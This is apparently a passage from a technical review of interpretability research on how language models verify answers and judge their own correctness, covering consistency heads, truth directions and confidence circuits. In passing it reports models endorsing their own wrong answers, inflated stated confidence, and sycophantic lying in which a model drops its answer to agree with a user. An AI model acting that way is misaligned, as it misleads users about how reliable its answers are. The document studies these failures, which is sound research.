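The researchers used edge attribution patching to trace the circuit for the verdict, with pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the solution contained an error. Between 100 and 900 edges, less than 0.1% of the total, accounted for almost all the difference between "valid" and "invalid". Most were in the middle layers, at the position of the final number.

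Several attention heads there, which the researchers call consistency heads, attend more strongly when the digits of the final number match the digits of the sum. For example, if the solution contains 13 twice, the attention of one head in layer 12 of Qwen2.5-1.5B is high for both pairs of digits. If it contains 16 and then 13, the attention is high between the two 1s but low between the 6 and the 3. The researchers also found heads that attend more strongly when the digits differ.

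If the verdict depends on these heads, the models should accept a solution that repeats the same wrong number, such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." They mostly do. The table gives the percentage of prompt pairs that each model judged correctly, rejecting the solution with the error and accepting the matching one without it.

| Model | Error in the sum only | Same error in both places |
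|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.5 | 12.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 87.7 | 12.3 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 89.5 | 41.0 |

Flipping a coin for each verdict would get 25% of pairs right, so three of the four models did worse than guessing on repeated errors. Yet all four gave the right sum every time they completed the equation themselves.

To test whether the consistency heads control the verdict, the researchers ran Qwen2.5-1.5B on solutions with a repeated error. They replaced the attention patterns of six consistency heads with patterns from solutions where the two numbers disagreed, and error detection improved. Patching two to six consistency heads in each of the other models also improved detection. They used randomly chosen heads as a control.

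This is good evidence that a few heads can determine the verdict, but not that the model has detected that 5 + 8 is not 16. The transplant simulates a mismatch between two numbers that are the same. The researchers also multiplied the transplanted attention by 3.1 to 3.4, depending on the model, which gave the heads more influence than they can have in ordinary use.

### A sum that arrives too late

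The models can calculate the right sum but don't use it to check the solution. The researchers' explanation is that the models compute the sum too late for the consistency heads to use it. They trained linear probes to read the right sum from the residual stream while the models processed solutions with a repeated error. The probes became nearly perfect only in the higher layers, whereas the consistency heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B are in layers 12 and 13 of 28.

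A head in layer 12 can only read what earlier positions contained when they entered layer 12. If the model works out 13 in layer 22, that head can't read it at the final number, however much earlier in the text the sum appears.

The researchers then supplied the missing number by adding the residual stream from layer 22 at the first digit of the written sum to layer 1 at the second digit. Qwen2.5 processes numbers one digit at a time, so at the "1" of "16" it is already predicting the next digit, and the correct one is 3. The addition therefore puts information about the 3 where the model processes the 6, early enough for the consistency heads to use it.

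Accuracy on repeated errors rose by about 81%, apparently meaning percentage points, and accuracy on solutions with an error only in the sum didn't fall much. Simply making the model answer "invalid" more often couldn't produce this gain, because the model also has to accept the correct solution in each pair. The model seems able to use the computed sum in its check once the sum reaches the right layer.

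Similar additions worked well in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3-Mini but gave only a modest gain in Llama 3.2 3B. Llama reads "16" as a single token, so it never predicts the second digit after reading the first. This may explain part of the difference.

The explanation fits some models better than others. Phi-3-Mini caught the most repeated errors, and its middle layers already contained some information about the right sum, as the explanation predicts. But Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B caught the fewest, even though its middle layers also contained some of this information.

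The experiments cover only sums of two single-digit numbers, in models with fewer than four billion parameters. They mainly provide evidence about where in the model computing and checking happen. The researchers traced a separate circuit for computing the sum and found it mostly in the higher layers, but they report overlap figures only for the circuits that detect two kinds of error. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, the circuits that detect an error in the sum and an error in the final number have an overlap (intersection over minimum) of 0.92. The researchers didn't test how damaging the computing circuit affects verdicts or how damaging the checking circuit affects sums, so they haven't shown a double dissociation.

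### Information about errors before the answer

A model's activations may contain information that could expose a mistake just before the model makes it. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, had Gemma 2 2B add three-digit numbers and recorded its activations at the equals sign, just before the answer. Half of the answers in their dataset were wrong. In the last layers, one probe could read the first digit the model was about to write, and another could read the first digit of the right answer, each with over 90% accuracy. Most of the detectors they built from such probes were also over 90% accurate at predicting whether the model's first digit would be right.

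The model represents digits around a circle, like the hours on a clock, so a probe that read them along a single line failed. A probe that measured the angle θ around the circle and converted it to a digit, 10θ/2π, did about as well as a small neural network.

The two numbers to be added were readable at layer 5, but the answer became readable only much later. This suggests that the probes weren't doing the addition themselves, as a powerful probe might. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model probably contains partial, noisy information about the right answer, which the probes clean up.

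They also used their detectors to flag suspicious steps in word problems that required only addition. Asking the model to redo the flagged steps corrected up to 11% of the wrong ones without spoiling any right ones. An outside probe can therefore check an answer using information from the position that produces it. Their experiments don't test whether the model itself uses this information in the same way. It may not, since *COMPASS* (2026) found that several attention heads carry a readable signal of properties like correctness, but intervening on most of them doesn't change the written answer.

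### Checking in the middle of a solution

Once a model has written a number down, that number is available from the first layer onwards, in time for a check in the middle layers. Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before their final answer, can check intermediate results in this way.

Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, studied such checks in a version of Qwen2.5-3B that they had trained with reinforcement learning on CountDown. In this game, the player combines a few numbers to reach a target. Given 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, the model tries one combination after another. It writes "(not 28)" after each failure and "(this works)" after 40 × 14 / 20. The format hardly varies after training, so the first word in the brackets, "this" or "not", gives the verdict.

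A linear probe could predict the verdict from the activations just before it, usually with over 90% accuracy after the first few layers. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, so Lee and colleagues looked for neurons whose vectors were similar to the probe's directions. In the second half of the network, many of the most similar vectors favour words like "correct" and "yes", or Chinese words for "failed" and "impossible".

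Switching off 50 success-related neurons in each of the later layers made the model less certain, but "this" remained the most likely next word after a correct attempt. Switching off the failure-related neurons as well had a larger effect. These neurons matter even after a correct attempt because inactive neurons in this model have slightly negative values instead of zero, so an inactive failure-related neuron pushes slightly towards success.

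Attention heads in earlier layers mattered more. When the model reaches a correct result, 33 of its 576 heads direct at least 10% of their attention to the target number in the prompt. Turning off all 33 almost always stopped the model from recognising a correct solution. Turning off just three, all in layer 17, had a similar effect. The weights of these three heads activate the success neurons most strongly, and without them the activity of most of those neurons fell sharply. The model then labelled correct solutions as wrong and kept trying new combinations.

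These heads resemble the consistency heads, since both compare a written number with another number in the text. But in CountDown the check affects what the model writes, because the model keeps searching when it should stop.

Steering can produce the opposite mistake, where the model accepts a wrong answer. Lee and colleagues added the probe's success direction to the activations in layers 24 to 36. When the target was 46, the steered model reached 52, declared success, and gave the equation for 52 as its final answer. They give only three such examples and no success rate, and in one of the three the model soon went back to searching.

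The ablation shows that the verdict controls what the model writes next, but not whether checking and computing use the same heads, because Lee and colleagues turned the heads off only when the model was about to give a verdict. The same heads might also help with the arithmetic or with choosing the next combination. Turning them off throughout the solution and scoring the arithmetic would test this.

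The three heads are also only part of the mechanism. Other ways of ranking the heads gave different sets, of up to 17 heads, that could disable the check. Head 14 in layer 17 appeared in every set.

Reinforcement learning seems to have strengthened an existing mechanism rather than created one. In the original Qwen2.5-3B, given five worked examples in the prompt, turning off heads that attend to the target still disabled the check, but turning off the three heads from layer 17 had a smaller effect. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model, Lee and colleagues needed to turn off 351 heads to make the model label a correct attempt as wrong. Even then, it usually recovered by writing something like "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." This model may have other ways to check a result that the ablation left intact.

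### Answers and uncertainty about them

In CountDown, the model can check a result against the target in the prompt. A factual question comes with no such target, so researchers have studied a different kind of evaluation, an estimate of how likely the model is to be right.

In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked whether the components that produce an answer also produce the model's uncertainty. They had each of eight Llama and Gemma models, with 2 to 13 billion parameters, answer every question 32 times. They then trained a probe to predict the share of right answers from the last layer's activations at the end of the question, before the model had written anything.

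In one experiment, they blanked out the subject of a question, then restored the original activations in one place at a time. They measured the probability of the right answer, m, and the probe's output, p. If both depend on the same places, each restoration should recover the same fraction of both:

(m_restored − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted) = (p_restored − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

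Suppose blanking out the subject lowers m from 0.9 to 0.1 and p from 0.8 to 0.4. A restoration that brings p halfway back, to 0.6, should also bring m halfway back, to 0.5. In most cases, this rule explained over 60% of the variation in m. In 403 of 414 combinations of model and question, it did significantly better than with randomly shuffled locations.

Teplica and colleagues also set whole attention or MLP layers to zero, one at a time. Layers that mattered for accuracy tended to matter for the probe as well. This relationship was statistically significant in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, but the median R² was only 0.33. When they zeroed random groups of layers and estimated each layer's effects on accuracy and on the probe, the R² between the two effects ranged from 0.06 to 0.53.

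There were also systematic exceptions. For example, when the question was who owns Google Street View, restoring the word "Google" raised the probe's confidence but lowered the probability of the right answer, "Google".

Some sharing is built into this design, because the probe's prediction and the first word of the answer both come from the last-layer vector at the position where the model is about to write its answer. Damage to this vector that ruins one is therefore likely to ruin the other. The prediction also comes from the probe rather than the model, and it comes before the model has answered. Teplica and colleagues suggest applying similar methods to the confidence models state in words.

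Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found that stated confidence depends much less on the state that produces the answer. In their main experiments, Gemma 3 27B answered trivia questions and then rated its confidence. Steering, patching and noising the activations at the position just before the answer, which produces its first token, did not affect the rating. The same interventions at the line break just after the answer affected it substantially.

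Kumaran and colleagues swapped the line break's activations between questions to test whether they carry confidence or just the content of the answer. Activations from a low-confidence question lowered the confidence rating for a high-confidence one, even though the text of the question and answer stayed the same. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had less effect.

They also blocked attention between positions, using a prompt with a rating scale from 0 to 9. When the rating position couldn't attend to the line break, up to 21% of ratings changed. When it couldn't attend to the question and answer, about 10% changed, no more than in a control condition. The rating therefore seems to draw on an assessment that the model forms right after the answer, before the request for a rating. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation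 in ratings, so this assessment isn't just a summary of how probable those tokens were.

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model's evaluation is computationally distinct from the generation of the answer. This can be consistent with Teplica and colleagues' result, because one experiment compares layers and the other compares positions in the text. A transformer applies the same layers at every position, so the same heads and MLPs could retrieve a fact before the answer and again afterwards to assess it. Researchers could test this by finding the components that retrieve the fact, removing them only at the line break, and measuring whether the ratings still distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

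Neither the swaps nor the blocked attention could change the answer, because it was already in the prompt. The same is true of the interventions in *Wired for Overconfidence*, where Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) traced a circuit that inflates stated confidence in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B. They compared prompts containing the model's own wrong answer with the same prompts with the right answer substituted. Removing 3,000 edges, less than 0.6% of the total, reduced the models' preference for high ratings over low ones by 74 to 79%.

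Zhao and colleagues then steered ten of the circuit's components. On one set of questions, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 49 to 11 percentage points in Qwen and from 57 to 2 in Llama. The smaller gap doesn't show that the models became better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, because a model that gave every answer the same rating, equal to its average accuracy, would have no gap.

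### Deciding whether to answer

An evaluation that comes before the answer can change what the model writes. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces an example in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers approximated the model's MLP layers with 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept, and followed the connections between them.

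When someone asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologises and says it can't find a record of him. A group of "can't answer" features promotes this reply, and they seem to be active by default whenever the model responds to a user. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for familiar people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

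Strengthening the known-answer features for the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Suppressing them for the Jordan question sometimes made it reply with words like "Hypothetical". The mechanism that controls whether the model answers is therefore at least partly separate from the one that supplies the fact, since the model can answer without having a fact to give.

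The decision to answer or decline also seems to depend on whether the name is familiar, rather than on whether the model can answer the question. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the known-answer features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline instead.

Lindsey and colleagues are cautious about how complete this account is. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes.

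*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes a similar limitation in multiple-choice questions. Activations just before the answer predicted the model's confidence fairly well, with an R² of up to 0.58. They were much worse at predicting whether the answer would be right, with an AUROC of 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. Any remaining information about correctness didn't help predict whether the model would abstain. The model seems to abstain when it is unsure, whether or not its answer would be wrong.

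### The states before "wait"

Reasoning models often write "wait" before reconsidering something. Tsui's experiments showed that adding the word can also make ordinary models correct errors they would otherwise leave alone. This raises the question of whether the activations just before "wait" contain an evaluation that leads the model to reconsider.

In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) looked for such a signal in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They decomposed the activations after layer 15 into 32,768 features and estimated how much each feature, at the token before "wait", contributed to the probability of "wait". They then studied the 50 features that raised the probability most and the 50 that lowered it most.

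Many of the features that made "Wait" more likely seemed to do little more than produce the word. Strengthening them often led to output like "WaitWait". The features that made it less likely had more varied effects. On a problem that asks for three prime numbers adding up to 100, steering along different features made the model return to its first approach, express doubt, drift into irrelevant memories, or conclude and give an answer. Steering against the feature for concluding made the model look for another possibility.

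These activations can influence the reasoning that follows, but the experiment doesn't show that they evaluate the reasoning so far. Troitskii and colleagues tested all 100 features on this one problem and steered every newly generated token as well as the one before "wait". They also added vectors up to 1.5 times as long as the activations, and some outputs broke down into repetition.

They tested four features on 100 competition mathematics problems, steering only the first 100 tokens. The median solution became 21 to 45% longer, but accuracy did not clearly improve. The model solved 81% of the problems without steering. With three of the features it solved between 79% and 84%, differences that could be due to chance with only 100 problems, and with the fourth it solved 61%. A more direct test would be to check whether the features are more active before "wait" when the preceding step is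 wrong, as they might be if they carried a useful judgement about errors. A later section describes how other researchers steered backtracking along a direction that tracks value.

### What the check can use and what it can change

The cases differ in whether the check can use the result that the model computed, and in whether changing the check changes later text.

| Case | What the model writes | What it evaluates | Can the check use the computed result? | Does altering the check change later text? |
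|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-digit sums | The sum, in a separate task | A solution in the prompt | Only after researchers add it to an early layer | Only the verdict |
| CountDown | Attempts to reach a target | The result of each attempt | Yes, as written text | Yes, the model searches on or stops too soon |
| Predicted uncertainty | A short factual answer | Its chance of being right, read by a probe | Yes, both use the same final vector | Not tested |
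| Stated confidence | A short factual answer | The finished answer | Yes, as written text | Only the rating |
| Familiar names | An answer or an apology | Whether it can answer | No, it decides before answering | Yes, it guesses or declines |
| Before "wait" | A chain of thought | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, the reasoning takes another course |

The timing of the evaluation explains much of the last column. Altering an evaluation made before or during the writing can have large effects on the text, but a verdict on a finished answer can't change that answer, whatever mechanism produces the verdict.

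Even then, the effects are mostly on whether the model answers, continues or starts again. Disabling the CountDown check makes the model keep searching, but Lee and colleagues didn't test whether its arithmetic changes. Strengthening the known-answer features makes Claude 3.5 Haiku name a sport for Batkin, but doesn't give the model any knowledge of him. An evaluation can therefore control whether the model answers or keeps going without sharing the components that work out the answer.

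The results for sums also suggest why models may approve their own mistakes. A model that writes "5 + 8 = 16" is likely to repeat the 16 in its conclusion, and consistency heads miss this kind of repeated error. Asking the model to redo the sum before it gives a verdict should help, because the text would then contain a new result for those heads to compare with the 16. It would help less if the model made the same mistake again.

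## Truth and correctness directions

The check in CountDown compares two written numbers, so it wouldn't help a model judge whether an actor appeared in a film. That would require a more general signal of whether a claim is true. If a model used one such signal both to write answers and to judge them, the two tasks would share an important representation.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reviews the early evidence that a model's activations contain a signal separating true statements from false ones. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a small neural network to classify statements as true or false from these activations. Burns and colleagues (2023) found a similar signal without labels by contrasting pairs of statements that can't both be true. Marks and Tegmark (2024) reported that the activations for true and false statements lie on opposite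 sides of a flat boundary, and that the difference between the two groups' averages is enough to find the truth direction.

Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) then tried to steer a model toward more truthful answers by adding such directions to the outputs of its attention heads while it wrote.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) found that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers failed on negated statements. Poulis and colleagues saw a similar failure in Llama 3.1 8B. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" classified new examples almost perfectly but got nearly every negated statement wrong. A probe that only detected whether the city and country belong together would behave this way, since a match makes an ordinary statement true and a negated one false. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement.

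Wording can also skew a probe's results. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares Marks and Tegmark's probes with a classifier that uses only the words of each statement. After training on statements that one number is larger than another, this classifier got every "smaller than" statement wrong. Marks and Tegmark's probe did little better in Llama 2 13B, where it got 7% right, but it got 55% right in the 70B version.

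### Reading, answering and judging

A model can read a claim, complete one itself, or be asked to judge one. Most truth probes are trained on activations from reading, so they may not apply to writing or judging.

Poulis and colleagues compared reading a statement with judging it. They trained one probe at the end of a plain statement and another at the end of the same statement when it followed the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts about cities, the two probes' directions were almost perpendicular. Requests to judge that were worded quite differently produced very similar directions, so the difference seems to come from the request to judge rather than its exact wording.

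But the probes transferred better than these angles suggest. For the simplest facts, a probe trained on plain statements did much worse on judging prompts only at certain layers. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, offer a possible explanation. The ordinary cosine counts every dimension equally, including thousands along which the activations hardly vary. Their alternative weights each dimension by how much it varies, using the covariance matrix Σ of the activations:

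cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

Two probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine similarity of −0.8, so they look almost opposite. If the first dimension has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1, weighting each dimension by its variance raises the similarity to 91/109, or 0.83, because the probes differ only in the second dimension, which varies little. In Llama 3.3 70B, the weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Poulis and colleagues report only the ordinary cosine, so their near-perpendicular directions may overstate how much the signal changes between reading and judging.

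A detector can also perform much worse on answers a model writes than on answers it reads. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, trained a detector on activations recorded as Qwen2-7B read right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. They measured its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is chance). The AUC was 0.957 on answers the researchers supplied and 0.688 on answers the model chose.

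This drop may be due as much to the answers as to the activations. Many of the wrong answers that researchers supply are ones the model would never generate. The wrong answers it does generate are mostly ones it rates as plausible, so a detector that partly tracks this plausibility will score them too highly.

### Separating correctness from self-judgement

*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) tests whether a probe trained to find right answers might instead be finding answers the model endorses. Models usually endorse their right answers and reject some of their wrong ones, so only cases where correctness and endorsement differ can show which one the probe has found. If a model answers that 14 × 14 is 197 and then says that it believes this answer, a correctness probe should score the answer low and a self-judgement probe should score it high.

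Answers fall into four groups, according to whether they are correct and whether the model judges them correct. The table uses invented average activations with only two coordinates. The first coordinate depends on correctness and the second on the model's judgement, which has twice the effect of correctness.

| Group | Answer | Model's later verdict | Average activation | Score along W_mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
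| A | Right | Endorsed | (1, 2) | 10 |
| B | Right | Rejected | (1, −2) | −6 |
| C | Wrong | Endorsed | (−1, 2) | 6 |
| D | Wrong | Rejected | (−1, −2) | −10 |

The score comes from the contrast between answers that are right and endorsed and answers that are wrong and rejected:

W_mix = μ_A − μ_D = (2, 4)

Here μ is a group's average activation. If 90 of 100 answers belong to groups A and D, a probe that labels every answer with a positive score as correct will be 90% accurate, even though it always matches the model's verdict and is therefore wrong on all ten answers where that verdict is mistaken.

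Lu therefore splits the contrast into two directions. One compares endorsed with rejected answers, and the other compares right with wrong answers, in each case giving the four groups equal weight:

W_self = [(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)] / 2

W_correct = [(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)] / 2

In the example these are (0, 4) and (2, 0), which add up to W_mix. The test is how each direction ranks the answers in groups B and C. A correctness direction should rank correct answers that the model rejected above wrong answers that it endorsed, and a self-judgement direction should do the reverse.

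Lu tested Qwen2.5-7B and 14B, Llama 3.1 8B, and OLMo 3 7B. Each model answered mathematics problems and questions about which actor played a film character, eight times per question. Lu kept questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, and picked one of each. Lu then showed the model each of the two answers and asked, "Do you believe the answer above is correct?" Lu used only pairs in which the model gave "Yes" a probability of at least 0.7 or at most 0.3 for both answers.

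The activations come from the last token of the answer, before the model has seen any request to judge it.

### The signal that transfers

A direction that represents correctness in general should work on films after training on mathematics, and vice versa. The table shows each direction's AUC on answers where correctness and self-judgement conflict, averaged over the middle and later layers. The AUC measures how well W_self identifies endorsed answers and how well W_correct identifies correct ones.

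| Model | W_self, maths to films | W_correct, maths to films | W_self, films to maths | W_correct, films to maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.44 |

The self-judgement direction was above chance in all eight tests, while the correctness direction was below chance in all eight, so it tended to give higher scores to the wrong answers that the model endorsed. A direction computed from correctness labels alone, without the model's verdicts, showed the same pattern in every test.

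Even on new questions from the same domain, the correctness direction ranked the conflicting answers in the right order only for Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics.

Lu ruled out several simpler explanations. The gap between the two directions remained when Lu compared only answers to the same question, matched the length of the text, and adjusted for the probability the model assigned to its answer. Random directions and directions from shuffled labels didn't reproduce the gap. The directions also transferred to MMLU, a set of exam questions, and TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, though Lu hadn't used either benchmark to find them. In all 16 combinations of model, training domain and benchmark, the self-judgement direction was above chance and the correctness direction was below it. After adjusting for the answer's letter and probability, the gap disappeared in one of the 16.

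A direction for self-judgement might only be a direction for saying "Yes". To test this on the two benchmarks, Lu asked the models to reply with X or Y, swapped the meanings of the letters, and averaged the results. The gap stayed positive in all 16 cases, though four estimates were very uncertain because the model had rejected only 4 or 13 right answers. The directions still came from the original yes/no question.

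The below-chance scores don't establish that the models have no signal for correctness apart from self-judgement, because such scores can also arise when the two effects point in partly the same direction. Suppose that correctness shifts both coordinates by ±1 and self-judgement shifts the second by ±3. The group averages are then (1, 4) for right and endorsed answers, (1, −2) for right but rejected ones, (−1, 2) for wrong but endorsed ones and (−1, −4) for wrong and rejected ones, and W_correct is (2, 2). Right but rejected answers score −2 on this direction and wrong but endorsed ones score 2, so it fails Lu's test, even though the first coordinate separates right from wrong answers perfectly.

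Another of Lu's analyses suggests that something like this happens in the real models. When Lu used all four groups and held self-judgement fixed, right answers scored somewhat higher than wrong ones along the transferred correctness direction in all eight tests. But self-judgement affected that score more than correctness did. In six of the eight tests, the self-judgement direction was also more sensitive to correctness than the correctness direction was. The correctness direction therefore seems to add little information beyond the self-judgement direction, although a probe trained specifically on conflicting answers might do better.

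The sample also limits what Lu's results show, because it includes only questions that the model sometimes gets wrong. The models' verdicts on these questions were poor. Qwen2.5-7B endorsed 75% of its wrong answers in mathematics, and Qwen2.5-14B rejected 55% of its right ones. The results show which signal a probe follows when the model's verdict conflicts with the answer's actual correctness, but not how often the two conflict in ordinary use.

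Correctness probes may still be useful. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that Qwen3-14B's stated confidence on trivia questions was off by an average of 18 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the estimates of a probe trained on its activations. Such a probe can benefit from recognising easy questions, a shortcut that Lu's pairs remove.

### A verdict foreshadowed at the end of the answer

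Lu finds that by the last token of an answer, before the model is asked to judge it, the activations already carry information about what the model's verdict will be. This may be Lu's most useful finding on whether the representations are shared.

The model also has access to this information when it later judges the answer. The judging conversation begins with the same question and answer, and a transformer's activations at a token depend only on the text up to that point. So the model computes the same vector again, and attention heads at later positions can read it.

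That doesn't mean the verdict is computed there or that the judge uses the signal. For example, an answer's apparent fluency or familiarity could leave a trace in the activations at its last token, and the judge could respond to the same quality by rereading the text, without using that trace. Lu didn't intervene on the activations and describes the results as associations. The self-judgement signal may also reflect commitment to an answer rather than an assessment of it, or a more general kind of approval. A later section describes an axis that preferences and factual assent seem to share.

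Experiments like the swaps that Kumaran and colleagues performed at the line break after an answer could settle this. That position is very close to where Lu finds the self-judgement signal, though Kumaran and colleagues used a different model, which gave ratings rather than yes/no verdicts. Still, both results are consistent with an assessment that forms around the end of an answer and that a later request can retrieve.

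This assessment comes after the answer is complete, so it can't have guided the writing of that answer, but it may affect what the model writes next. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes another of Kumaran's experiments, in which models answered a question, rated their confidence, and later decided whether to give the answer to a user. The ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted correctness. In Gemma models, steering along a direction specific to stated confidence changed how often the model withheld its answer.

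A probe trained to detect correctness can pick up other properties besides self-judgement. Kim, In and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, studied tasks in which Qwen2.5-7B uses software tools over several steps. They trained probes on histories without errors, then tested them on histories that contained a mistake, where the next step either continued the mistake smoothly or corrected it. Probes on the residual stream performed at or below chance because they tended to score the steps that continued the mistake higher. Kim and colleagues conclude that these probes track whether a step fits the earlier text.

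A probe trained on the model's attention patterns, however, recognised the corrections well above chance. The network therefore contained information about correctness, but not along the direction the residual-stream probes had learned. The training data contributed to this. In an error-free history, a step that fits the text is usually right, so training did not require the probes to distinguish fitting the text from being correct.

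### How far truth directions reach

Researchers disagree about whether models have one truth direction or many. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) argues for many. It reports that probes transferred only between tasks whose directions were similar, and that most pairs of directions were nearly perpendicular. It counted a pair as nearly perpendicular if the cosine similarity was below 0.5, which is a loose threshold because 0.5 is far above the similarity expected by chance.

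*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that the failures on negated statements depend more on the language model than on the probe, and tests this in Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It counted any AUC above 0.5 as a success, which is a generous standard. Poulis and colleagues say its probes transfer well across simple logical changes but less well to benchmark questions.

They suspected that difficulty was part of the reason, so they varied it within one subject. They gave Llama 3.1 8B statements about which cities are in which countries, some of which required counting. A probe trained on simple facts still worked when the list had two cities but mostly failed when it had five. A probe trained on two-city lists had an AUC of only 0.57 on five-city lists, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on five-city lists. Statements that required several steps of arithmetic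 gave similar results. A truth direction may therefore work best when the model can recall the answer, and poorly when it has to compute one. The harder statements were also longer, which could account for some of the decline.

Ying and colleagues try to reconcile the two sides by proposing that general and specialised truth directions coexist, and that a probe trained on one subject picks up a mixture of them. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes transferred well among definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They almost completely failed on sycophantic lying, where the model abandons its earlier answer to agree with a user who claims expertise (AUC of about 0.55). Probes for other kinds of truth did better on sycophantic lies in the version of the model without chat training, with an AUC of 0.74 compared with 0.62 after chat training.

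A single probe trained on all these datasets did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence that a general direction exists. But if the truth of facts varied along one coordinate and the truth of logical claims along another, a probe that added the two coordinates would do well on both kinds of statement even though the model represented them separately. A more convincing test is to train the probe on several subjects and test it on one left out of training.

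Cho and colleagues did this with four datasets. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had an average AUC of 0.39 to 0.66 on the other three, depending on the model. Training on three datasets and testing on the fourth raised the average to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five models with instruction training. The GPT-2 models gained almost nothing, but they were older, smaller and had no instruction training, so it isn't clear why. The gain in the other five models is good evidence that some of the signal is common to different kinds of question. Given Lu's results, though, the common part could be the model's approval of an answer rather than the answer's correctness.

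Part of the confusion may come from classifying every statement as either true or false. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) added statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Across 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, common probes often confidently labelled these statements true or false. The probes also transferred poorly between statements about cities, medicines and word definitions.

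Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad then trained separate probes for true, false and neither, using every token of a statement instead of just the last, and these probes transferred better. The directions for true and false weren't exact opposites, so a low truth score doesn't necessarily mean that the model represents a statement as false. Similarly, if a judge can only answer "Correct" or "Incorrect" and has no information about the subject, an answer of "Incorrect" doesn't necessarily mean that it represents the statement as false.

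*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) lists further failures. For example, paraphrases and typing errors can mislead some probes. The paper balances the training labels for its own probes so that features of the answer alone can't predict the labels. This sensible precaution controls for the answer's wording but not for how the model would judge the answer.

### Steering the written answer

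Cho and colleagues used steering to test whether a correctness direction can change what a model writes. They trained a probe on right and wrong answers to 200 TruthfulQA questions, then added the probe's direction to the residual stream of Qwen2-7B at layer 20 while the model answered the other 617.

Without steering, 56% of the answers were wrong. The strongest steering away from correctness raised this to 61%, and the strongest steering towards it lowered it to 52%. The difference between these two extremes was 9.1 percentage points, compared with less than 1 point for two control directions. About half of the difference came from making the answers worse, so steering towards correctness reduced the error rate by only about 4 points.

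The table gives this difference for each of the six steered models. A positive number means the model made fewer errors at the positive end of the range than at the negative end.

| Model | Correctness direction | Random direction | Random direction at right angles to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | +9.1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | +9.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +10.0 | +2.1 | +3.2 |
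| Llama 3.2 3B | +5.3 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.4 | +1.6 | +0.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +2.8 | −3.1 | −4.5 |

The pattern is consistent, but it is weaker in the last three models. With 617 questions, two independent runs could differ by about 5.5 points by chance. Comparing answers to the same question would reduce this uncertainty. In Gemma 2 2B, both control directions changed the error rate more than the correctness direction did.

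A bigger concern is how Cho and colleagues decided which answers were right. They counted an answer as right if it shared more words with the benchmark's right answers than with its wrong ones. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and replies, "People often say Sydney, but that is a mistake." The reply shares "Sydney" with the wrong answer, so it may count as an error. A direction that only made the model choose different words could therefore change the measured error rate. In a separate test on 300 answers, Cho and colleagues compared this method with using a language model as the judge. The two methods agreed so little that the researchers did not report a result.

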